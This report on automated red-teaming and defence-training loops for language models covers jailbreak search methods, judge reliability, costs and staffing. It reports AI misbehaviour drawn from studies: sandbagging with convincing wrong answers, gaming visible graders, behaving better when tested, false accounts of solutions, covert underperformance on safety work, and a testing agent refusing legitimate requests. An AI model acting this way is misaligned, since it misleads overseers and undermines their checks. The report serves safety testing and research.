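General libraries such as VERL can handle the weight updates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used VERL to train both an attacker and a defence in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. But these libraries don't define what counts as a bad e-mail.

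The company lacks software that turns a failed test into a training task. A test report may contain only the attack and the assistant's answer. For training, the company also needs the inbox as it was before the attack, the place where the attacker is allowed to write, and a reward that remains valid when the attack changes. OpenAI gets these by converting its existing training tasks, but a small company may have few tasks to convert.

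Public code is also not always licensed for commercial use. The company would have to check the licences for the software, the attack data and the attacker model separately, since a permissive licence for one does not cover the others.

### What carries over between models

A package would be more useful if it included knowledge of attacks as well as software. OpenAI's experiments had mixed results on whether attacks carry over between models, since many that beat one model failed against others. Zymet and colleagues tested whether knowing which attacks to try first would carry over better.

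Their method, Adaptive Instruction Composition, uses a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than 8 trillion ways, far too many to test. In its simplest version, with one tactic, each trial runs as follows:

1. The program draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic.
2. A small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts how well each will work. Some randomness in the predictions gives unfamiliar combinations a chance, and the program picks the highest score.
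3. An attacker model writes a prompt from that combination, and the target model answers it.
4. A judge rates the answer, and the network updates its predictions.

The attacker model itself does not change. The researchers tried two settings of the network, a subtle one that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what has already worked. They then used networks trained on one target against another without further training. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded.

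| Method | Against Mistral-7B | Against Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| Subtle, trained on the same model | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| Subtle, trained on the other model | 31.2% | 18.4% |
| Aggressive, trained on the same model | 56.7% | 45.0% |
| Aggressive, trained on the other model | 55.5% | 25.4% |

The transferred networks beat random choice every time, so a package could include one as a starting point. Comparing them with the same-model figures somewhat overstates how well they do, because those figures include the early trials, when the network had learned little. Even so, the aggressive network trained on Mistral lost much of its advantage against Llama, the harder target, so a developer with a well-defended model would still benefit from training its own. Each run of 10,000 trials took 70 to 120 GPU hours.

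Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the method more than doubled the success rate of random combinations, but this is true only of the aggressive setting, which also produced less varied attacks. Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting's 4,500 successes came from 1,052 different harmful requests, while the subtle setting's 1,552 successes came from 1,321. The subtle setting may therefore be better for producing training data, even though it succeeds less often. All the targets were open-weight models, so the results may not hold for closed commercial systems.

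Defences can also carry over to other models if they sit outside the model they protect. Zhang, Li and colleagues built EvoSafety, which places a separate 3-billion-parameter model in front of the main one. For each prompt, it finds the two most similar attacks in a store of past attacks and writes a short safety instruction. In one mode, the main model reads this instruction before the prompt, and in the other, the system uses it to decide whether to block the prompt. They trained the defence against an attacker that draws on a library of known techniques, and kept the main model's weights fixed.

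The defence was tested on attacks that had already beaten the unprotected models, including attacks from a method not used in training. With the safety instruction, that method succeeded 14.8% of the time against a 4-billion-parameter model and 21.7% against a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding recent attacks to the store, without any retraining, lowered the rate to 4.3% for the small model but only to 19.9% for the large one.

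In blocking mode, EvoSafety stopped more than 98% of these attacks and almost never blocked a harmless prompt. However, the harmless prompts were school mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, few of which a filter would be likely to mistake for attacks, so the test barely measured over-refusal. The e-mail company would need to test the filter on real messages about passwords, payments and complaints.

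RvB changes software or filter rules without training any model. In each round, its attacker reports a weakness and its defender makes a change, which carries over to the next round. Huang and colleagues tried it on ten known vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program, and after five rounds the defences stopped 90% of them. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated instead of competing, many apparent repairs stopped attacks only by breaking the program. The gap between apparent and genuine repairs reached 60 percentage points in that system and was zero in RvB.

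The same approach worked less well for jailbreaks. RvB's filter rules reached a defence success rate of only 45%, with almost no false alarms. A software patch can remove the fault that an attack depends on, but a filter rule has to cover many wordings of the same request. Training-free repair therefore looks most useful for the code around the e-mail assistant, such as the part that checks addresses before sending.

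### What each developer must redo

Even with good software and a stock of attacks, the company would have to write its own policy. One customer may want the assistant to send passport details to a travel agent, while another may not want it to send them to anyone. The attack goals, the judge and the examples of harmless requests all depend on that policy.

Each new tool also needs its own attacks. Gemini 2.5, for example, was trained on attacks through e-mail but remained vulnerable to some attacks through a calendar. If the e-mail company adds a calendar, strangers can reach the assistant through invitations, which become a new edit point. The company also has to add calendar actions to the simulation and decide which of them would be harmful.

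Supporting other languages takes similar work, since Singhania and colleagues found many more failures in long conversations outside English. The attacks must be translated, and the judge must be able to recognise a harmful answer in each language. When the company changes its underlying model, it can reuse the simulated inbox and rerun the old attacks, but it must also search for new ones because the new model may fail in different ways.

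### Why the strongest attackers may stay private

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it releases. It says this keeps the malicious abilities it trained into GPT-Red away from adversaries. The concern is reasonable because GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, and people may still be using those models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a stronger attacker produced a safer defender, so keeping strong attackers secret may leave developers who have only weak ones with weaker defences. OpenAI has published part of what these developers need, IH-Challenge's tasks and grading programs, but they must find their own attacker.

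Zymet and colleagues propose giving attack data only to verified safety researchers and checking the institutional affiliation of anyone who asks for trained weights. These controls may achieve little, because they have published the procedure and an attacker could use it to train a new network in about 100 GPU hours. Withholding GPT-Red is a stronger barrier, since few groups could repeat a training run of that size.

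A hosted service could be a compromise. ACEA's interface lets an attacker take part in tests by answering web requests, so its owner doesn't have to hand over the weights. The owner could accept only verified developers, limit the number of attacks and allow each customer to test only its own product. The customer would still receive working attacks, because it needs them for training, and it could leak them or use them to train an imitation of the attacker. The e-mail company would also have to let another company, perhaps a competitor, probe an unreleased product.

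## How to tell whether the training worked

Suppose the company with the e-mail assistant runs an attack-and-defence loop for a week, and the share of attacks that succeed falls from 30% to 2%. The assistant may have become harder to attack. But the rate would also fall, and the training log would look much the same, if the attacker had narrowed to a few tricks that the assistant now recognises, if the assistant had started refusing most requests, or if it had learned to write harmful answers that the judge marks as safe.

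### Why the training score proves little

The attacker, the judge and the list of goals all helped to shape the assistant during training. If all three miss the same fault, it will remain after training and will not affect the score.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give wrong answers on purpose, then tried to undo this by reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge. On olympiad mathematics, almost no run improved the model's true accuracy. The model instead learned to write convincing wrong answers, so the reward from the judge could rise without any gain in accuracy. The researchers could see this because mathematics has an answer key, which a judge of harmful text usually lacks.

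A good score on a public set of attacks is weak evidence that the training worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of the 12 had reported success rates near zero. The study assumed attackers with ample computing power, so it shows that someone can break these defences, but not how much computing power they would need.

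Three of the 12 defences relied on training against attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on image classifiers that training against attacks gives meaningful protection only when the developer keeps optimising the attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. This is a reason to train with a loop that keeps updating its attacks rather than with a stored set, and to test the loop's defender with attacks from outside the loop.

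### Building a separate test

The company should stop training, freeze the assistant and test it with parts that the loop did not use.

| Part of the test | What the company could do | Problem it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks | Keep one whole kind of attack out of training | The assistant recognises only familiar attacks |
| Unseen scenarios | Add a calendar or a shared folder | The defence works only in the inbox |
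| Fresh adaptive attacker | Let a new attacker practise on the finished assistant | The old attacker had stopped finding new faults |
| Different judge | Use a model from another developer, and code where possible | The assistant had learned to exploit the training judge |
| Human checks | Pay people to attack, and have others read a sample of verdicts | All the models miss the same fault |

Randomly splitting one collection of attacks is not enough to test whether the training worked, because near-copies of the same attack end up in both the training and test sets. OpenAI went further with GPT-Red and held out whole datasets. Skye and Eam's final check used the same sources and grader that they had used during development.

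Changing the scenario can matter more than changing the wording. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the model was a chatbot. When it controlled a web browser, it carried out 74% of the harmful tasks when asked directly, and all of them under a combination of attacks. A company that tested only the chatbot would have learned little about the browser agent.

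People still find faults that automated attackers miss. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their competition collectively succeeded on all of them. The competition had more than 500 participants, so a few hired testers may not do as well.

A paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 criticises tests made of single prompts, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In Anthropic's example, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a partner, and each question looks harmless when read alone.

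The same paper separates tests of how a model behaves from tests of what changed its behaviour. To learn whether the loop helped, the company needs to compare its assistant with a second one, trained on the same ordinary data for the same time but without the attacks. OpenAI and Google have published no such comparison for their released models.

Even a well-built test becomes less reliable if the company adjusts its training after each result, because the adjustments gradually fit the assistant to the test even if it never trains on the questions. Silver's *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* describes the same mistake among researchers who reword their prompts until the score on supposedly held-out data improves. Silver recommends adjusting prompts on a separate validation set and reporting how much they were adjusted. The company could likewise check its validation results every day and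 run the final test only once.

### How much depends on the judge

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. Franco used HackAgent, an open-source red-teaming toolkit, to attack Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. A quick scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and a panel of other models rechecked each one. In the study's first version, from June, the panel had three members, and two had to agree to confirm a success. But one member confirmed 99 to 100% of the cases it reviewed, so a single vote from either of the others was usually enough.

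Franco later replaced this panel with five judges, four of whom must agree. The number of confirmed jailbreaks fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Claude Fable 5. The new judges also disagree widely, with the strictest confirming 20.0% of the flagged answers and the most lenient 66.5%. The table gives the attack success rate under different voting rules for the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models.

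| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks best under every rule. Fable 5.1 looks safer than Opus 4.8 if the rule requires one or two votes, but less safe if it requires three or more. The choice of rule could also reverse the result when a developer compares a model before and after training, so the developer should choose the rule in advance.

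The panel saw only the answers that the scorer had flagged. It could remove false alarms but could not recover the successes that the scorer had missed, so Franco treats his rates as lower bounds. A developer can estimate both kinds of error by having people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers. If p is the true success rate, the judge will report:

`measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)`

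Here s is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose s is 90% and f is 2%. If training lowers the true rate from 10% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 10.8% to 2.88%, and more than two thirds of the remaining "successes" are false alarms. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

`p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01`

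The correction works only if s and f stay the same, and training can change both by pushing the defender towards answers that the judge misreads. The company therefore needs a new human sample for each version of the assistant.

Those readers need to read whole answers. In a small sample that Franco read himself, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and most of those went on to supply what the attacker wanted. He has not checked the panel against human readers at scale. According to Business Standard's account of Anthropic's paper, model judges may also favour long answers and models from their own developer.

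### One attempt or fifty

As with the ten tries per recipe page, a low success rate can add up over repeated attempts. If each of k attempts has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is:

`1 − (1 − p)ᵏ`

If each attack attempt has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). Halving the success rate per attempt to 2% only lowers that chance to about 64%.

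| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some goals are much harder than others. An average success rate of 4% per attempt could mean that 4 goals in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, in which case 50 attempts at each goal achieve no more than one. If half the goals have an 8% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance, about 49% of all goals will be achieved at least once in 50 attempts.

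Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer show the effect. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten tries, but the measured figure was only 78.6% after 200. In Franco's search, which allowed up to three rounds of rewriting, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came in the first round. If every round had offered the same chance of success on the remaining goals, there would have been about 718 successes in total.

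An attacker that studies each failure can do better on its fiftieth attempt than on its first, and someone who finds a working attack can share it with thousands of people. A live service, however, may block an account after repeated failures. The company should therefore run all 50 attempts and report the result for each goal instead of calculating it from the success rate of a single attempt.

### Refusals, lost ability and later training

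A small rise in the refusal rate can mean many needless refusals. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests, one extra percentage point means 100,000 more refusals. Suppose the service also receives 10,000 attacks, and training lowers their success rate from 30% to 10%. The training then prevents 2,000 harmful answers, with 50 needless refusals for each one. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they are rude jokes.

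Small tests cannot detect a one-point rise in how often a model refuses harmless requests. If the model refuses 5% of them before training and 6% afterwards, a test with a separate set of 250 prompts for each version has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on the difference, twice the change itself. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes roughly 4,200 prompts per version, though giving both versions the same prompts can lower that number. Large losses, such as the 29-point fall in the share of harmless requests that AdvGame's Llama defender answered, are much easier to detect.

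Refusals also distort the attack success rate. Franco found that Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of the attacks in his comparison, against 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Under the automated search, attacks succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. Counting only the attempts that drew an answer, the rates were 9.74% and 12.07%, so much of Fable 5's advantage came from refusing to answer. Refusing an attack is the right response, but a developer would want to know whether the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble one.

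Refusing can be unsafe. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test of refusals, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply and to be told where to find human help. Business Standard reports that this is one of Anthropic's reasons for judging what an answer says as well as whether the model refused.

Lost ability may not show up on school-style tests. Both IH-Challenge and Self-RedTeam made models worse at ordinary conversation, so the e-mail company should measure whether its assistant still writes good summaries and sends the replies that users asked for.

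Any safety gain must also last through later training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then began giving dangerous and immoral advice on unrelated subjects. This suggests that a customer who fine-tunes a model for a narrow task may accidentally undo some of its safety training.

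Later training can also erase a change unintentionally. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on training between pretraining and post-training. Training a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly made it behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. The experiment did not involve an attack-and-defence loop, but its results are a reason to repeat the safety tests after the last stage of training.

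Each new release needs the same tests again. In Franco's study, the success rate of a single persuasive rewording rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1, while the success rate of automated search on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. The size of these changes is uncertain because he used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, but a stronger attacker would not explain why the child-safety success rate fell.

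### Should a developer train on its own tests?

When a test finds a fault in a model, developers can use the results to train the model to fix it, but the test is then no longer a reliable measure of the model. Some writers on LessWrong argue that developers should keep training and testing strictly separate for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. They say that a developer that trains on everything it can measure has no way left to find out what it has built. The opposing view is that leaving findings unused means releasing a model with known faults.

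A made-up example shows what each side is worried about. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and a test catches 90% of deceptive models and passes every honest one. If the developer discards the models that fail, about 9% of those that pass are deceptive (0.05 ÷ 0.55). Now suppose the developer trains on the test instead. This makes half of the deceptive models honest, but the other half learn to pass the test 90% of the time. The share of all models that are deceptive falls from 50% to 25%, but the share of passing models that are deceptive is 23% (0.225 ÷ 0.975), rather than 9%.

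Training on the test made more of the models honest, but it also made passing the test weaker evidence of honesty. Discarding the models that failed gave a safer final model, but it takes about 1.8 complete training runs to get each model that passes, which few developers could afford for a large model. Training on the test would be the safer choice if it made nearly all the deceptive models honest. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for real systems.

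Some evidence suggests that training on test-like situations can make models better at recognising tests. The LessWrong post *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on a wider range of important situations. In the discussion below it, one participant says that, as they understand it, Anthropic did much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model became better at recognising tests. Another replies that this would be bad news, because the alternative is to avoid training on what matters most and hope that good behaviour carries over. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reports a similar result from work with OpenAI, where some alignment training at least doubled how often a model showed awareness of being tested.

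The case for training on red-team findings is strongest for ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injections, because the developer can generate new attacks afterwards and a program or a human reader can often confirm whether one worked. But there are few independent ways to detect deception, and a model that learns to pass one of them may become harder to catch with the others. A sensible compromise is to train on most of the attacks found, keep some kinds of attack entirely for testing, and never train on the signals that detect concealment.

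It takes deliberate effort to keep the signals used for evaluation separate from those used in training. For example, developers read a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises what the CoT contains, the model may stop writing such thoughts down while still acting on them. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns that developers can put this kind of pressure on many properties they meant to leave alone, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them.

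### Failures a loop may miss or teach a model to hide

The training loop rewards only the behaviour that the judge evaluates. A model that has stopped misbehaving would earn the same reward as one that misbehaves only when no judge is present, so training would not favour the honest model.

Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the most flawed training environments they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to grading. When the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did harmful things it otherwise refused to do. A loop whose scenarios never included a visible grader would have missed the harmful behavior.

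Some models behave better when told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It suggests an easy check, which is to run the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test.

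Fable 5.2 also gave false accounts of its own solutions. On a first skim, peralice believed these accounts and suspected the graders were wrong to flag cheating. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had reported. Human checkers should therefore compare what an agent did with what it reported.

Some failures do not look like misbehaviour. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's findings on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. In the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem, its monitors did not flag it as misalignment. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that Astra may have found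 the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse outright. An attacker rewarded for drawing out harmful text would not look for this kind of failure. To detect it, a developer would need pairs of tasks that differ only in their framing.

Training can sometimes remove deliberate underperformance. In the experiment where the model gave wrong answers on purpose, reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed. Supervised fine-tuning on the weak judge's answers, followed by reinforcement learning, recovered 88 to 99% of the model's true performance, according to The Decoder. But the researchers had created the fault themselves and knew what to look for.

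Developers are also trying to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic updated its auditor Petri in January 2026 to produce more realistic conversations, because a model that detects a test may act more cautiously than it would in use. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and training environments from pretraining data. Cam says that the case rests heavily on intuition and that experiments are still under way. Filtering pretraining data would not affect what a model learns during the loop itself.

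Developers can check their tests by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether the tests find it. Anthropic did this in January 2026 and reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. Redwood Research argues that such exercises do not yet strongly support claims that an alignment test is reliable. The exercise is informative only if the planted fault resembles one a real model might have, and a model trained to sabotage openly may be much easier to catch than one that has learned to hide it.

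## What it costs in computing, staff and access

The e-mail company pays for the computing behind every attack, answer and verdict in the loop, and for the tests afterwards. It can estimate these costs fairly easily. It will find it harder to determine whether it can hire people who can tell a real failure from a grading error, and whether it has permission to use other companies' models for this work.

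### A cost model

Companies that rent out models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A rough estimate of the cost of one run of the loop is:

`cost = N × [a + k × (d + j)] × p + H × r`

N is the number of attacks, and a is the number of tokens the attacker uses on each one. The defender answers k times while the attacker revises its attempt. Each answer takes d tokens, each verdict takes j tokens, and p is the price per token. The last term covers the training update, where H is the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour) and r is the price of each.

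Suppose the company runs 50,000 attacks on a plain chatbot. For each attack, the attacker uses 5,000 tokens, the defender gives 11 answers of 1,000 tokens, and the judge uses 1,500 tokens on each answer. That makes 32,500 tokens per attack and 1.625 billion in all, which would cost $1,625 at $1 per million tokens.

Eleven answers per attack is realistic. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025), which describes a way to train attacker and defender together, the trained attacker needed 6.4 to 14.8 attempts on average to get its first success.

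The company's real product costs far more to attack because it is an agent. In a single run it might read a dozen e-mails, use several tools and write a reply. That could take 100,000 tokens, and the judge must then read the whole record. Each attack requires eleven runs, which take 2.2 million tokens including the judging. For 50,000 attacks, that is about 110 billion tokens, or $110,000 at the same price.

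Prices range from well under a dollar to tens of dollars per million tokens, depending mainly on the model. The table shows the bill at three assumed prices.

| Price per million tokens | Chatbot, 1.625 billion tokens | Agent, 110 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $406 | $27,500 |
| $1 | $1,625 | $110,000 |
| $10 | $16,250 | $1.1 million |

Providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, so a single price is a simplification. If reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5, the chatbot example comes to about $4,825. An agent also rereads its earlier work before each step. If a run grows by 5,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, the model processes about a million tokens instead of 100,000, though providers often discount repeated text. The token bill also excludes failed training runs, harmless requests, the final tests and staff wages.

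Fewer attempts per attack would save money. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker for agents that typically needed two to five rounds to succeed in tests on customer-management software. With five runs per attack instead of 11, the agent example would cost about $50,000. But DTap's figure is the number of rounds needed for a success, so it gives little information about attacks that never succeed. A defender that improves during training will also take more attempts to beat.

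### Hardware and running times

The training update needs little hardware for small models. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026), a study of attacks that give the model a persona, used the most modest equipment, four RTX 3090 graphics cards made for home computers. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used one machine with eight A100s. The table compares these studies with others that trained defenders of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

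| Study | Hardware | Running time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Self-RedTeam) | 4 H200s | 2 to 4 hours | 8 to 16 |
| *Disentangling Intent from Role* | 4 RTX 3090s | 5 hours for the attacker, 3 for the defender | 32 |
| *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* | 8 H800s | About 6 hours | 48 |
| Paulus and colleagues (AdvGame) | 16 H200s | Up to 48 hours | Up to 768 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues (AdvGRPO) | 4 A100s | Not given | Unknown |
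| Yu and colleagues (DACE) | 8 A100s | Not given | Unknown |

These processors differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, even AdvGame's 768 hours would cost only about $2,300. The experiments with repair agents also used little computing. Skye and Eam's agent worked for 12 hours with one GPU. Chen and colleagues' agents made about 150 half-hour training runs for each failure, a total of about 75 GPU-hours per failure.

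But the table gives the cost of one run with settings that already work. Paulus and colleagues found theirs after extensive tuning. If another developer needed 20 full-length runs to find good settings, those runs would use 15,360 GPU-hours, or about $46,000 at the same rate. Costs also rise with model size, as *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* reports for models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

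Part of the difference in the number of processors between studies comes from engineering. Liu and colleagues ran the training, the text generation and the judge on four processors by loading and unloading models in turn. Paulus and colleagues used eight processors to generate text and another eight to train.

Yu and colleagues use extra computation to prevent forgetting, in which a defender loses its resistance to old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. Their program stores up to 4,000 successful attacks and replays some of them. It counts each attack's successes (s) and failures (f) and estimates its threat as (1 + s) ÷ (2 + s + f). An attack with three successes and one failure scores 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. The counts shrink by 10% each round so that old results matter less. The program favours attacks with high scores but sometimes retries those it has tested only a few times. Each defender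 step uses 32 old attacks alongside 64 new ones, which adds about 25% to the number of outputs the models must generate per round.

GPU-hours also leave out fees for rented models. Yu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write about 40,000 examples to prepare their attacker. *Disentangling Intent from Role* used Qwen3-Max, through an API, as its attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their judge, and also as the target when they trained the attacker alone.

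The largest developers use far more computing power, as GPT-Red's training run showed. OpenAI's separate search for universal jailbreaks used 700,000 A100-hours, which would cost $2.1 million at $3 per A100-hour. A single machine with eight A100s would take about ten years to complete that search.

### Training an attacker and using one

A small developer can benefit from a strong attacker without repeating GPT-Red's training. Someone has to pay to train the attacker once, but many developers could then use it. AdvGame's trained attacker, for example, writes ten attacks of up to 500 tokens for each goal without any search. At least one of the ten worked on 55.6% of goals against the original Qwen model, a higher rate than the search method PAIR achieved.

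The attacker uses only 15% of the tokens in the chatbot example and about 0.2% in the agent example. The defender and the judge use the rest. A developer that borrowed a strong attacker would therefore avoid the cost of training it but still pay for most of the loop. It could, however, afford an expensive attacker. If the attacker's tokens cost ten times as much as the others, the agent example would cost only about 2% more.

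A borrowed attacker succeeds less often as the defender learns. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 11.3% of goals against the defender trained alongside it. An attack in the chatbot example costs about 3 cents, so each success would cost about 6 cents at the original success rate and 29 cents at the lower one. Eventually it becomes worth retraining the attacker. Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI, for example, says it will run automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use.

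### One operator and 674 attacks

An AI agent can take over some of the skilled work of testing. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent built by its authors' security company, Dreadnode. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 ways of scoring the answer, runs the tests and writes a report.

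In the demonstration, one operator used the agent to test Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, on 68 goals. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. The attacks took 7,727 attempts, or about 11.5 per attack. Those attempts would cost about $23 at $1 per million tokens, using the token counts assumed for the chatbot example.

Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, which is generous. It matches their 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak and another 20 a partial one. The other 152 findings, all apparently of low severity, seem to come from attacks that the system also recorded as refusals.

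The test was also narrow. As Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out, Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The agent used three attack methods and covered only harmful content and bias. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment takes days. They claim the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time people doing the same job by hand or compare the agent's choices with experts'.

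Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model directing the tests had refused some legitimate requests because it classified the operator's goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training did this for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, so an agent that relies on one could be least useful for testing the most serious risks. The team therefore used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge.

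The agent can export successful attacks for fine-tuning, but the developer still has to supply good answers and retrain the model. Someone also has to check the findings. Reading all 573 at two minutes each would take about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the test.

### The people a loop needs

Small developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so it is hard to say how many of these developers could run an automated red teaming and blue teaming loop today. The research gives a better idea of the skills they would need.

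The first is reinforcement-learning engineering, where small choices can have large effects. When Bullwinkel and colleagues set the maximum bonus for varied wording at 0.1, their attacker kept some variety, but at 0.15 its output became incoherent. In another test, when they added the reward scores together without first normalising each one, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 21.8% to 30.4%, and results varied much more between runs. The training still looked stable and the defender stayed helpful, so an inexperienced engineer might not have noticed a problem.

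*Disentangling Intent from Role* recommends using the same version of vLLM, a program for running language models, throughout an experiment, because different versions can change the results or make memory use unstable.

Someone also has to turn the company's policy into a scoring rule. In AdvGRPO, the judge gives the defender's answer three marks from 0 to 10, and the attacker's reward is:

`reward = match with the attacker's goal × (harm + detail) ÷ 200`

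The attacker earns zero for an answer unrelated to the goal, however harmful the answer is. It earns 0.5 for an answer that gets full marks for matching the goal and for detail, even if the judge finds no harm in it. The defender's reward is one minus the attacker's, so the defender would lose half its reward for that harmless answer. Whether this penalty is right depends on the product, and a programmer may not be the best person to decide.

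Judging some answers takes specialist knowledge. A language model may rate a chemistry answer as dangerous because it sounds technical, or fail to detect that the instructions would not work. The e-mail company is more likely to need an expert in payment fraud than a chemist, while a developer of a general chatbot may need both.

Security staff have to ensure that a successful attack on the simulated inbox cannot send a real e-mail, and control who can see the attacks. Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attack prompts, training records and copies of the attacker in controlled settings. The company also needs a way to report any fault it finds in a base model made by someone else. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing Llama Scout's harmful answers.

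Finally, the company needs people who can evaluate the results. Help Net Security argues that testing agents make it less important to know how to build a test and more important to know which findings matter. Dreadnode's demonstration labelled 232 findings critical, and a developer would have to decide which to fix, which to accept as known risks and which to dismiss as scoring errors.

In a ten-person company, one employee might cover several of these roles, but the time still costs money. Suppose two engineers, who each cost the company $200,000 a year, spend three months on the loop. Their time costs $100,000, about 60 times the token bill in the chatbot example and nearly as much as the bill in the agent example. Tools that save working time would therefore help far more than cheaper tokens for a chatbot, while both would matter for an agent.

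### Terms of use and closed weights

A company with enough money and staff may still lack permission to use a rented model for this work. Commercial providers commonly forbid customers from getting around a model's safeguards without approval, or from using its outputs to build a competing model. These terms vary and change over time, so the e-mail company would have to check the current ones for each job it gives to a rented model.

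| Job | What the rented model does | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Writes attacks | The model refuses, or the provider treats the requests as misuse |
| Judge | Gives verdicts that become rewards | The provider may count this as training on its outputs |
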